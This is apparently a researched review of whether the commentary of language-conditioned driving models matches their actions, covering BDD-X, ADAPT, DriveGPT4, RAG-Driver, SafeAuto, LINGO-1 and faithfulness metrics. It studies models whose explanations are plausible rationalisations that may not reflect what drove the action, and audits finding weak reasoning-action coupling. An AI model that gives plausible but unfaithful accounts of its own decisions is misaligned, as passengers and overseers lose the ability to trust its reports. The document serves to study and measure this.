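# Does the commentary of language-conditioned driving models match what the car does?

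## What driving commentary is, and what it means for it to match the action

Driving commentary is text that a self-driving model produces about what it is doing or about to do, and why. A typical line is "Slowing for the pedestrian." The model also outputs an action, which controls the car, and developers present the commentary as an explanation of that action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that a sentence of this kind makes two claims, that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. Either claim can be false even if the sentence sounds sensible.

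### From camera images to a trajectory

Autonomous driving long relied on a chain of separate modules to detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path. An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single neural network. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network takes in camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the ego state (the car's own speed, heading and recent path), and outputs a trajectory. A trajectory is a list of waypoints $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$ that give the car's intended positions at set moments over the next few seconds. Some models instead output control signals for the steering angle, throttle and brake. Most of these models first learn by imitation. Engineers record expert drivers and train the network until its output is close to what the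 experts did.

A network of this sort drives without giving reasons. A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds language. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and generates text, joined to an "action head" that turns the model's internal state into something the car can execute. Some heads compute the waypoints directly as numbers, some choose among candidate paths, and some refine random noise into a path. Others write the action in the same tokens the model uses for words. Many VLAs also name a meta-action, a manoeuvre such as "slow down" or "change lane left", which sits between free text and exact waypoints.

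A commentary can match the model's planned trajectory and still misdescribe what the car does, because a separate controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking and can depart from it. For example, the default controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used set of simulated driving tests, sometimes steers towards a point on the route instead of towards the model's own waypoints (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026, *Comfortably Stuck*).

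### Three ways of connecting the text to the action

In some systems the text comes after the action. *RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose driving branch runs without any language and logs camera frames. A language branch later uses those frames to write commentary on the moments somebody wants explained. The car has braked before the sentence "slowing for the pedestrian" exists, so the sentence cannot have influenced the braking. It may still be right about the cause, but a language branch trained on example commentaries can write a sensible sentence from any image with a pedestrian in it, whatever made the car brake. An explanation composed to fit an action, without access to what caused it, is a rationalisation.

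Other systems compute text and action from shared internal features. An early example is the driving captioner that Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented in *ADAPT*. One video encoder turns the camera frames into features. A text head uses them to write two sentences, one on what the car is doing and one on why, while a control head uses them to predict signals such as speed and course. Training minimises a plain sum,

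$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}}.$$

The text term of the loss compares the generated sentences with a human annotator's, and the control term compares the predicted signals with the recorded ones. No term compares the generated sentences with the predicted signals. The two outputs will match if both heads are right, because the annotator and the recording describe the same drive. But if one head errs, the loss does not train the other to agree with it, and either head can run without the other.

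Even when the text head and the control head share features, the text head can respond to the pedestrian while the control head responds to the brake lights of the car in front. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that producing action and rationale in the same forward pass (one run of the network) "eliminates potential mismatches". This removes one kind of mismatch, where the explanation lags behind an updated driving model, but it doesn't prevent the two heads from responding to different things.

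The remaining arrangement puts the text first. The model generates reasoning text, which researchers often call a chain of thought, and the action decoder takes that text as an input. Here, at last, the text can influence the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a model as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o),$$

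where $o$ is the observation (images and ego state), $z$ the text and $a$ the action. The trouble sits in the last factor. The action depends on $z$ *and* on $o$, and nothing in the formula prevents the decoder from learning to use $o$ alone, in which case $\pi(a \mid z, o)$ is simply $\pi(a \mid o)$ and the text makes no difference. This is not a far-fetched worry about some badly designed model. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write their reasoning first, and their decoder draws on both the image features and the stored representation of the text, as Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLADriveBench*. Nor does a model that puts out both text and a trajectory necessarily belong to this group at all: Manalu and colleagues note that in OmniDrive, another driving VLA, the planning head does not take the reasoning as an input.

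If the decoder had no access to the images, it could not bypass the text, but it would lose precision. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that language describes geometry and motion only indirectly. "Slowing for the pedestrian" does not specify whether the car should stop in ten metres or in thirty. The commentary and the action might still not match, since the decoder could turn "slowing" into the wrong motion.

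### Grounding, agreement and dependence

"Does the commentary match?" is really several questions, and the pedestrian sentence shows where they come apart.

Commentary is grounded if it is true of the scene. Anyone with the camera images can check whether there is a pedestrian, but it is harder to check whether the car is slowing *for* the pedestrian, because "for" makes the pedestrian the reason. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) distinguishes three roles an object can play, using the example of a car approaching a green light with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked vehicle on the shoulder. The light is *active* because the car's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different if the light had been absent for the preceding two seconds. The pedestrian is *dormant* because they don't affect the car now but could within half a second by stepping out. The parked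 vehicle is a *distractor* because it is visible but irrelevant. If a car slows for a red light and the commentary says it is slowing for a dormant pedestrian, the commentary is right that the pedestrian is there but wrong about the reason.

The commentary agrees with the action when it describes the manoeuvre the car makes. For example, commentary that describes the car as slowing agrees with the action if the car slows. Checking this requires only a comparison of the two outputs, not an experiment.

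Dependence means that changing what the commentary says changes the action accordingly. Observation alone cannot show whether the car would still slow if the text said the road was clear. That takes an intervention, in which the experimenter replaces the text, holds the images and the ego state fixed, and lets the decoder produce a new trajectory. Tang and colleagues set out what a sound test requires. Changing the reasoning should change the action predictably, and changing irrelevant text should not, so replacing "slowing for the pedestrian" with "slowing for the person on foot" should leave the trajectory about the same. The replacement must also be text that the model could plausibly encounter, since gibberish may disturb a decoder for reasons unrelated to meaning. And the experimenter should look for a change at the text's level of detail, so if the text says "slowing", the test should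 look for a change in manoeuvre rather than in exact coordinates.

The three properties can occur in any combination. In every row below, the text is "slowing for the pedestrian", and the last column shows what would happen if an experimenter replaced it with "the road is clear".

| What happens | Grounding | Agreement | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is crossing and the car slows. With the new text it would keep its speed. | yes | yes | yes |
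| A pedestrian is crossing and the car slows. With the new text it would slow just the same. | yes | yes | no |
| There is only a signpost, and the car slows. With the new text it would keep its speed. | no | yes | yes |
| There is no pedestrian, and the car slows for a red light. With the new text it would slow just the same. | no | yes | no |
| A pedestrian is crossing and the car keeps its speed. With the new text it would still keep it. | yes | no | no |
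| A pedestrian is crossing and the car keeps its speed. With the new text it would speed up. | yes | no | yes |

The top two rows cause most of the confusion because they look the same from the passenger seat. A person is on the crossing, the model produces a sensible sentence, and the car brakes. In the second row, though, the text and the action agree only because both respond to the same image, just as two passengers who spot a pedestrian will both tense without either having heard the other. Such agreement, however frequent, would not show that one caused the other.

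Dependence on the text is not always desirable, either. In the third row, the car brakes for a signpost because the text called it a pedestrian. The reverse error is worse, since a fully dependent car with a real pedestrian ahead would drive on if the text said "the road is clear". A cautious designer might want the images to overrule the text there. A weak response to an edited sentence is therefore ambiguous. The text may never affect the car's action, or it may affect it on an empty road but be overruled when something large and obvious fills the camera's view.

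### Plausible and faithful explanations

These distinctions build on an older one from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. Their standard example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful is the output of a text generator trained on human-written explanations. Much driving commentary is produced this way. Training rewards the generator for sounding like a person explaining a drive, regardless of what the driving part of the model computed.

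Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings apply to testing commentary. Human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Reference answers have the same problem, since they record what a person thinks the model *should* have done. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine an explanation tool that highlights meaningful words when a model is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. The tool would help users make better decisions without telling them anything about how the model works. Similarly, driving commentary that became garbled whenever the car was about to make a mistake would help a safety driver but would not explain why the car braked.

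They are equally suspicious of designs that supposedly guarantee faithfulness, and argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs testing like any other. This applies to both shared features and text-first decoding. Foutter and colleagues formally define the strict standard as mediation, meaning that the observation affects the action only through the text. They add that a model can write entirely consistent text while computing the action by a route that bypasses the text. Disagreement is therefore stronger evidence against faithfulness than agreement is for it.

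Dependence and faithfulness are related but different. If the model writes a sentence after braking, editing that sentence cannot change the braking, so the action does not depend on the commentary. The sentence might still be faithful, in that it correctly reports why the car braked. Testing this requires changing the scene. If the sentence blames a pedestrian, for example, one can remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether the car still slows.

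Jacovi and Goldberg thought that perfect faithfulness was probably unattainable and called for a measure of how faithful an explanation is, rather than a yes-or-no judgment. Researchers have not agreed on such a measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

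### Measuring the action

To say how far an action has changed, or how far it is from a good one, researchers need a distance between trajectories. The usual choice is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between waypoints that belong to the same moment:

$$\mathrm{ADE}(a, b) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert a_t - b_t \rVert.$$

Suppose a car is travelling straight at 10 metres per second towards a crossing. With the text "slowing for the pedestrian", the model plans to be 9, 16 and 21 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. The human driver in the recording was 8, 14 and 18 metres ahead at those times. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3 metres, so the average displacement error (ADE) is 2 metres. The gap at the last point, 3 metres here, is the final displacement error (FDE). Here ADE measures planning error, which is its ordinary use.

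If the text is replaced with "the road is clear", the new plan might be 10, 20 and 30 metres, which is constant speed. The gaps from the model's own first plan are then 1, 4 and 9 metres, so the ADE is 14/3, or about 4.7 metres. This ADE measures how much the edit moved the plan, not how well the model drives, and Manalu and colleagues use the term in this sense. If the plan had stayed at 9, 16 and 21 metres, this ADE would be zero, but the planning error would still be 2 metres.

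ADE measures the size of a change in trajectory but not its direction, which limits its use as a test of dependence. If the edited text had instead made the car brake harder and stop, putting it at 8, 12 and 12 metres, the gaps would again be 1, 4 and 9 metres. A car that speeds up on reading "the road is clear" can therefore get the same score as one that brakes to a stop, though only the first has responded to the meaning. When ADE is used to measure planning error, it can also penalise a safe manoeuvre just for differing from the recorded one, and Yang and colleagues point out that a smooth trajectory and a jerky one can be equally far from the expert's.

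It also matters whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop testing the model makes predictions on a recorded drive, and its output changes nothing that follows. If it fails to brake for the pedestrian, the next frame still comes from the recorded car, whose human driver did brake. The recorded ego state then already includes that deceleration, so a model could predict further slowing by extending the recent trend in speed, without using the pedestrian or the text. In closed-loop testing the model drives, nearly always in a simulator such as CARLA, and each new image depends on its earlier actions. Small errors can therefore compound, and a slight drift from the lane centre can grow until the car leaves the road. Some benchmarks fall in between, such as NAVSIM, which takes one plan from the model and simulates it for four seconds without letting the model revise it.

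Closed-loop driving can reveal effects of commentary that a single prediction cannot. An edit to the commentary that shifts each plan by a few centimetres may look negligible on recorded frames, but if the shift recurs at every step, the car can end up metres from where it would otherwise have been. A high closed-loop driving score is not evidence about the text, however, because a car that ignores its commentary can still drive well.

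## BDD-X and the models trained on it, 2018–2024

Driving models learn to write commentary such as "slowing for the pedestrian" from drives that people have already annotated with similar sentences. For years the usual source was one dataset, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), which Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) published in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, together with a model trained on it. That model and its successors up to 2024 are no longer current, but researchers still use the dataset. *X-Blocks* (2026) analysed the wording of 16,392 of its explanations, and *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) used it to test captioning models. BDD-X also shaped how researchers scored driving commentary, and those scores did not compare a model's text with its own action.

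### Labels from people who were not driving

The videos come from a larger Berkeley collection of dashcam recordings, made in cars with human drivers. BDD-X includes 6,984 of them, about 40 seconds each and 77 hours in all, along with logs of the car's speed, course and position. Kim and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept those who knew US driving rules and passed a qualification test. Each worker watched a video and imagined being a driving instructor. Whenever the driver did something worth explaining, the worker marked when it started and ended, then wrote what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. For one clip, a worker wrote that the car was changing to the left lane because a school bus was stopping ahead. The workers annotated a little over 26,000 actions, three or four per video.

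Observers wrote the explanations in BDD-X without asking the drivers. Kim and colleagues call these explanations post-hoc rationalisations, but argue that the reason can usually be inferred from the scene. This is probably often true, since a car that stops at a red light has almost certainly stopped for the light. But a driver may also slow down to read a house number or glance at a phone, and the dashcam records neither. The form still required the observer to give a reason. Many reasons in BDD-X describe a condition rather than an event. The word "clear", as in "because the street is clear", occurs 3,660 times in the explanations, against 649 for "pedestrian".

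Workers could also move back and forth through the video, so they might explain why the car slowed by citing something that came into view only afterwards. NVIDIA's labelling rules for its Alpamayo models later excluded this kind of hindsight.

Even a driver's honest account of why she braked might not explain why a network trained to copy her brakes, because the network may respond to different cues. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can collect human explanations of what the controller computed. A text generator trained on BDD-X therefore learns to describe a network's driving from annotators' guesses about why a human driver acted.

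The driving logs in BDD-X also contain errors. In *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) converted BDD-X captions into named manoeuvres and checked them against the logged motion and the images. The speed log is a GPS reading taken once a second, and it can show movement while the car is standing still. They removed 53 segments logged as moving in which the image hardly changed, and 55 supposedly stationary segments in which the heading drifted. These are few compared with the 8,838 BDD-X segments they kept. They checked the labels and logs but did not check model-generated text.

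### Scoring text by its overlap with a reference

Researchers usually score generated commentary by how many words it shares with the human-written sentence for the same clip. BLEU-4 calculates the fraction of the generated sentence's single words that also occur in the human-written one, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four fractions. METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms. CIDEr weights runs of words more heavily if they are rare in the dataset, so "school bus" counts for more than "the car". It also uses a different scale, on which scores above 100 are common.

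Shared words are a poor guide to shared meaning. Suppose the reference is "the car slows because the light is red" and a model writes "the car slows because the light is green". Seven of the eight words match, as do six of seven pairs, five of six triples and four of five runs of four:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.84,$$

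or 84 on the percentage scale that these papers use. The sentence is false and makes no sense as a reason. Meanwhile "a red signal makes the vehicle brake", which is correct, shares no pair of words with the reference and scores zero. For comparison, the models in this section score between about 7 and 11 on BDD-X explanations. Averaging over a couple of thousand clips evens out some of the accidents of wording, but a model that has learned the annotators' favourite phrases keeps its advantage.

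Kim and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on 998 training videos, each labelled by two workers. In 72% of the videos, the workers' counts of actions differed by less than three, which is a loose standard for clips with three or four actions. The time segments they marked overlapped by 0.63 on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Where the overlap was above 0.5, comparing one worker's text with the other's gave CIDEr scores of 142.6 for descriptions of the action and 97.5 for explanations. Random pairings scored 39.4 and 28.4, so the workers agreed well above chance on both what the driver was doing and why.

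Kim and colleagues then examined 165 clips for which both workers had written exactly the same description, such as "the car slows down". The two workers' explanations scored 200.7 against each other. When the researchers replaced one of them with an explanation from a *different* video with the same description, the score was still 136.7, about two thirds as high. Cars mostly stop for red lights and slow for traffic, so a person or a text generator given the manoeuvre can often guess the reason. A good explanation score is therefore weak evidence that the generator derived the reason from the scene.

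### Aligning the text with the controller's attention

Kim and colleagues distinguished rationalisations from what they called introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, and built a model to produce the second kind. The model has a controller that drives and a generator that writes the explanations.

The controller works on the latest four camera frames. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, divides the view into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and computes a list of 64 numbers, $\mathbf{x}_{t,i}$, for each region $i$ at time $t$. An attention map then gives each region a weight $\alpha^c_{t,i}$, with all the weights adding up to one, and the controller forms the weighted sum

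$$\mathbf{y}_t = \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\,\mathbf{x}_{t,i}.$$

The controller predicts an acceleration and a change of course from this sum, its memory of earlier steps and the car's current motion. A region with a weight close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum, so the map shows where visual information could have reached the output from. It may also mark regions that made no difference. Kim and colleagues knew these could be filtered out by testing whether a region has a causal effect on the output, but left this for future work.

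An added penalty discourages the controller from spreading its attention widely. The sparser attention maps are easier to read and led to better explanations, but they made the controller less accurate. The mean error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared at the penalty strength that gave the best explanation scores, and to 5.02 at the highest strength.

The text generator is a second network. It receives visual features from across the clip, along with the acceleration and change of course that the controller has just predicted, and writes the description and explanation as one sequence. The predicted controls let the generator describe what the controller would do rather than what the human driver did. The generator sends nothing back to the controller, which Kim and colleagues trained and froze before training the generator, so the action cannot depend on the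 text.

They tried two ways of tying the text to the controller's attention. Under strong alignment the generator has no spatial attention map of its own and uses the controller's weighted sums directly. Under weak alignment it computes its own map, $\alpha^j$, and training penalises the distance between the two maps:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\right).$$

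The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a view with only two regions, a traffic light and a parked van, the controller might put 0.8 of its weight on the light and 0.2 on the van. If the generator's map is the same, the divergence is zero. If the generator splits its weight evenly, the divergence is $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$, and if it puts 0.8 on the van, the divergence is about 0.83. Training thus pushes the generator towards the regions the controller used, but lets it differ where that helps the text.

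Both forms of alignment apply only to locations in the image, not to the objects there. One cell of a coarse grid can contain both a traffic light and a lorry's brake lights, so the controller may respond to the lorry while the generator writes about the traffic light, even if their attention maps are identical.

### What the human judges rated

For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a version with no alignment, which they called the rationalisation model. It also received the predicted controls. They picked 250 stretches of video at random and had three people grade each text from 1 (correct and specific) to 4 (major error). A text counted as correct if at least two judges gave it a 1 or a 2. The judges saw descriptions and explanations in separate rounds so that their grades for one would not influence their grades for the other.

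| Alignment with the controller's attention | Explanations judged correct | Descriptions judged correct | CIDEr, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 92.8% | 62.0 |
| Strong (shared map) | 62.4% | 90.8% | 66.1 |
| Weak (KL penalty) | 66.0% | 93.5% | 69.5 |

Weak alignment scores highest in every column, but the human ratings hardly separate the three models. The difference between 66.0% and 64.0% is only five explanations out of 250 (165 versus 160). Each figure has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, so the ratings cannot establish that weak alignment helped or that strong alignment did harm. Alignment has a clearer advantage in the CIDEr scores, but these measure only how close the wording is to an annotator's.

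Kim and colleagues suggest a possible reason why strong alignment did worst with the judges. The controller may attend to a spot because a stop sign could be there, and a generator that must use the same attention map then has to produce an explanation from a view of an empty kerb. If they are right, the text scored lower because it followed the controller too closely, and judges looking for a sensible reason would prefer a different model from researchers looking for a faithful one.

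A bigger problem with using the table as evidence about the controller is that the judges compared the text with video of a human driving. If the human stops at a crossing where the controller predicts acceleration, the judges mark "the car accelerates" wrong, although it matches the controller, and "the car stops" right, although it does not. The 93.5% is therefore the share of descriptions that match what the human driver did. The experiment did not measure how many match what the controller would have done.

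Kim and colleagues conclude only that alignment makes explanations more plausible to people. About a third of the explanations seemed implausible even to judges who had only the video to check them against.

By word overlap, the descriptions generated under weak alignment matched the reference more closely (215.8 on CIDEr) than one worker's description matched another's (142.6). The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different clips, but one would expect this result from a generator trained to produce the likeliest wording. Such a generator can match a typical annotator better than a second person with her own turns of phrase can.

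### ADAPT, DriveGPT4 and RAG-Driver

Because Kim and colleagues had frozen their controller, its features never adapted to generating text. Jin and colleagues thought this made the text worse, so in ADAPT they trained a shared video encoder on text generation and control together.

Joint training improved ADAPT's explanations and its speed predictions. The explanations scored 102.6 on CIDEr with the control head and 89.7 without it. Adding the text head reduced the typical error in speed from 3.4 to 2.5 metres per second, but the error in course stayed about the same (6.3 degrees without the text head, 6.4 with it). Training to predict speed evidently helps the encoder learn features that are useful for describing driving. This makes the text and the control predictions more likely to match, but these scores don't measure how often they do.

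ADAPT's control head receives 32 frames of a clip and outputs the speed and course for those same frames, so it can estimate how the car moved without deciding how to drive. The text head writes a description of the manoeuvre, then uses that description as an input when it writes the reason. When Jin and colleagues reversed the order, the description's CIDEr score dropped from 247.5 to 180.4, while the explanation's score fell by only about five points. Finding a reason for a stated manoeuvre seems easier than describing a manoeuvre after giving the reason, but people also compose rationalisations by starting with the action and then finding a reason for it.

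Jin and colleagues reported that judges accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's explanations, compared with 66.0% for Kim and colleagues' best model. But ADAPT's judges saw the true description of the manoeuvre next to the generated reason, whereas the earlier judges saw the reason alone. The procedures were more alike for descriptions, where ADAPT scored 90.0%, slightly below the older model's 93.5%.

*DriveGPT4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) dropped the separate heads. It fine-tuned LLaMA 2, a general-purpose language model, to take in eight video frames and answer questions about them. The model writes its predicted speed and turning angle as digits, in the same tokens as its sentences. In one example, the car is moving at 2.15 metres per second. The model describes it as slowing to a stop because the light has turned red, then predicts a speed of 2.09 and a turning angle of zero.

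BDD-X supplied 16,000 of the driving questions and answers used to train DriveGPT4. ChatGPT wrote another 40,000 without access to the video, using the BDD-X captions, the recorded controls and a list of detected objects. The training text therefore included guesses. For a clip of a right turn, ChatGPT wrote that the driver made sure the road was clear before accelerating, which nobody could know from a list of objects.

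Xu and colleagues also removed BDD-X samples in which the text was inconsistent with the control signals, so they had noticed that the human-written text in this dataset does not always match the human driving. They don't report how many samples they removed. Their three test groups total 1,809 clips, compared with 2,123 in the full test set, and the filter may account for some or all of the difference.

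The last of the three models is *RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Before the model answers, a search engine finds the two drives in the BDD-X training set most similar to the present one and adds them to the prompt, with the annotators' descriptions and explanations. The search engine learned similarity from the annotators' words, so two drives count as similar if people described and explained them alike. The prompt also lists the car's recent speeds, accelerations, curvatures and courses. The model then writes the description, the reason, and the next speed and course, in that order.

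In DriveGPT4's example and in RAG-Driver's prompts, the numbers come after the sentences. A language model generates each token from all the tokens before it, so the text could influence the action. In training, the sentences come from a human annotator, so the model can learn that "slows" goes with a lower speed. But it also has the recent speeds, which are probably a better guide to the next one. Replacing "comes to a stop" with "speeds up" in the model's answer, while leaving everything else the same, would show whether the text changes the predicted speed. The published experiments of Xu and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues do not include such a test.

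One of RAG-Driver's own comparisons suggests that better explanations don't bring better speed predictions. Adding two retrieved drives to the prompt raised the explanations' CIDEr score from 58.9 to 109.1, so their wording came much closer to the annotators', but the speed error went from 0.67 to 0.69 metres per second. The course error did fall, from 5.61 to 4.48 degrees. Retrieval changes the whole prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, but it would be surprising if the predicted speed had depended much on the reason given for it. The rise in CIDEr also fits the annotator study's finding that an explanation borrowed from another drive with the same manoeuvre scores fairly well.

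The three papers report the same kinds of scores, which makes them look easy to compare.

| Model | Reported by | CIDEr, descriptions | CIDEr, explanations | Speed error (m/s) | Course or turning error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Jin and colleagues | 247.5 | 102.6 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| ADAPT | Xu and colleagues | 227.9 | 80.0 | 3.02 | 11.98 |
| DriveGPT4 | Xu and colleagues | 256.0 | 98.7 | 1.30 | 8.98 |
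| ADAPT | Yuan and colleagues | 247.5 | 102.6 | 2.68 | 5.87 |
| DriveGPT4 | Yuan and colleagues | 214.0 | 102.7 | 1.09 | 4.57 |
| RAG-Driver | Yuan and colleagues | 260.8 | 109.1 | 0.69 | 4.48 |

Errors are root mean squares, which weigh large mistakes more heavily than small ones. Xu and colleagues report that DriveGPT4 describes the car's actions better than ADAPT, while Yuan and colleagues report that ADAPT is clearly better. The results differ partly because Xu and colleagues gave ADAPT eight frames instead of its usual 32 and tested on their filtered clips. The steep fall in speed error from ADAPT to the later models is also less impressive than it looks, because ADAPT estimates speed from the video alone, while DriveGPT4 and RAG-Driver get the current or recent speed in their prompts.

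The models also scored much lower when Yuan and colleagues tested them on 58 questions about drives in London, with commentary by a professional driving instructor. RAG-Driver's CIDEr score for explanations fell from 109.1 to 17.1, and ADAPT's fell to 8.6. The models may have understood London poorly, or a real instructor may just talk differently from an American crowd worker who imagines being one. CIDEr can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measures word overlap.

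In the table, CIDEr compares the generated text with the annotator's text, and the errors compare the predicted numbers with the driver's log. No column compares the generated text with the predicted numbers. Yuan and colleagues say RAG-Driver's texts are aligned with the control signals so that the explanations can be faithful, but their only evidence is these same separate scores.

### Why two good scores do not measure agreement

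If a model's text and control are each usually right, they must agree some of the time, but the scores are consistent with a wide range of agreement rates.

Suppose there are only two manoeuvres, slowing down and keeping speed. The text names the right one in 90 of 100 clips, and so does the control output. If both go wrong on the same ten clips, they agree every time, because with two options a wrong text and a wrong control must have picked the same wrong manoeuvre. If instead they go wrong on different clips, there are ten clips in which only the text is wrong and ten in which only the control is wrong, and they agree in just 80. In general, if the text is wrong in a share $e_t$ of clips, the control in a share $e_c$, and both in a share $b$, then

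$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e_t - e_c + 2b.$$

If both outputs have an error rate of 0.1, their agreement is $0.8 + 2b$, where $b$ is the rate at which both are wrong and can be anything from 0 to 0.1. If the errors are independent, $b$ is 0.01 and agreement is 82%. Shared features probably make the two outputs fail together more often than that, but this is a guess that can't be checked from the separate scores.

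Two cars can both score 90% on text and 90% on control, yet one agrees with its commentary in 80% of clips and the other in all of them. This difference matters to a passenger. In the first car, whenever the control output is wrong, the text describes the correct manoeuvre while the car does something else. In the second, the passenger gets advance notice of every mistake from the text. With more than two manoeuvres, text and control can also be wrong in different ways on the same clip. For instance, the text might read "turning left" while the car turns right, when it should have gone straight on.

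The real scores are less informative than this, because one can't convert a CIDEr score of 109.1 or a speed error of 0.69 metres per second into a percentage of clips with the right manoeuvre, or even into a range of possible percentages.

In ADAPT's human evaluation, judges rated descriptions and explanations both separately and together as full sentences. They accepted 90.0% of the descriptions and 90.3% of the explanations, but only 82.7% of the full sentences. That is close to the lowest joint rate the two separate rates allow, though the comparison is inexact because judges saw the true description beside each explanation when rating explanations separately. Jin and colleagues recognized the need to test the two halves of a sentence together, but they did not test the sentence together with the control signals.

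Common manoeuvres would inflate even a direct count of agreement between the commentary and the car's actions. In the set that Bao and colleagues built, about 88% of the BDD-X segments show the car standing still or driving straight ahead. If a text generator and a controller both ignored the road and independently picked "turning or changing lanes" at random 12% of the time, they would still agree in $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or about 79%, of clips. A useful test would have to report agreement on turns and lane changes separately, or correct for chance.

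### The missing test on BDD-X

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no work that compared a model's text with the same model's predicted controls on BDD-X. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to convert each generated description into manoeuvres from a list of 16, such as "decelerate" or "change to left lane", and to convert the car's recent speeds and courses into manoeuvres as well. These two conversions provide most of what an agreement test needs.

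Zhang and colleagues use a separate module to enforce traffic rules. It weighs the manoeuvre named in the text against rules such as stopping or slowing at a stop sign. If the module selects a different manoeuvre, it adds an instruction to the question ("the ego vehicle should stop"), and the model rewrites its description before predicting the next speed. The main results again score the text and the speed separately, so they don't show whether the predicted speed followed the corrected text. Descriptions scored 337.4 on CIDEr, up from RAG-Driver's 260.8, while explanations fell to 96.0 and the speed error fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues also report how often the named manoeuvre is correct, again judged against the human label.

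Bao and colleagues use a simple rule by which a car is decelerating if its speed falls by at least 10 kilometres per hour between the first and last second of a segment. One could easily apply this rule to predicted speeds and compare the result with the manoeuvre named in the text, except that DriveGPT4, RAG-Driver and SafeAuto predict only the next frame. The time to that frame also varies, because eight frames are spread evenly over clips of different lengths. In the DriveGPT4 example, a clip of 2.1 seconds, the next frame is about a third of a second away, and the drop from 2.15 to 2.09 metres per second is too small to distinguish a stop from a light touch on the brake. In one of RAG-Driver's sample prompts, where the car is also coming to a stop, the speed falls from 10.35 to 2.42 in a single step, which would take an ordinary car a couple of seconds. A fair test would need models that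 predict several seconds ahead.

Researchers have since run such comparisons on other data, with models that output whole trajectories. *dVLM-AD* (2025) compares the behaviour a model states with the trajectory it plans, using the nuScenes and WOD-E2E driving datasets, and finds different levels of agreement for speed and steering. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), several recent audits found that driving models' reasoning is often ungrounded or only weakly coupled to the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues found weak coupling in all four of the newer models they tested.

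## Wayve's LINGO-1 and LINGO-2, 2023–2024

Wayve, a London company founded in 2017 to build end-to-end driving models, launched LINGO-1 in September 2023. It used drivers' spoken commentary on their own driving to train the model, whereas the annotators of BDD-X had to guess why somebody else had braked. LINGO-2, which followed in April 2024, drove the car as well as commenting. Neither model is current any longer, but researchers still use LingoQA, the question-answering test that Wayve's team published between the two launches.

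### A commentator that did not drive

LINGO-1 generated a running commentary on video from a car's camera and answered typed questions about it. Heaven (2023), in *This driverless car company is using chatbots to make its vehicles smarter*, describes a demonstration by Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall. Kendall played footage from one of the company's cars, jumped to a random point and typed "Why did you stop?" LINGO-1 answered that the traffic light was red.

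The "you" in that question is misleading, because LINGO-1 did not drive the car and so had not stopped it. Wayve's launch press release, *Robot car talk*, describes LINGO-1 as an "open-loop driving commentator", which means that nothing it wrote affected the car. Yet the same press release offers LINGO-1 as a way to learn what affected "its driving decisions". The Decoder's *Knight Rider Lite* went further, saying that LINGO-1 inserts textual logic between perception and action, which would make its text part of the reasoning behind the car's actions. But the same article lists integrating LINGO-1 into the closed loop among the remaining technical challenges, so its text cannot yet have affected the driving.

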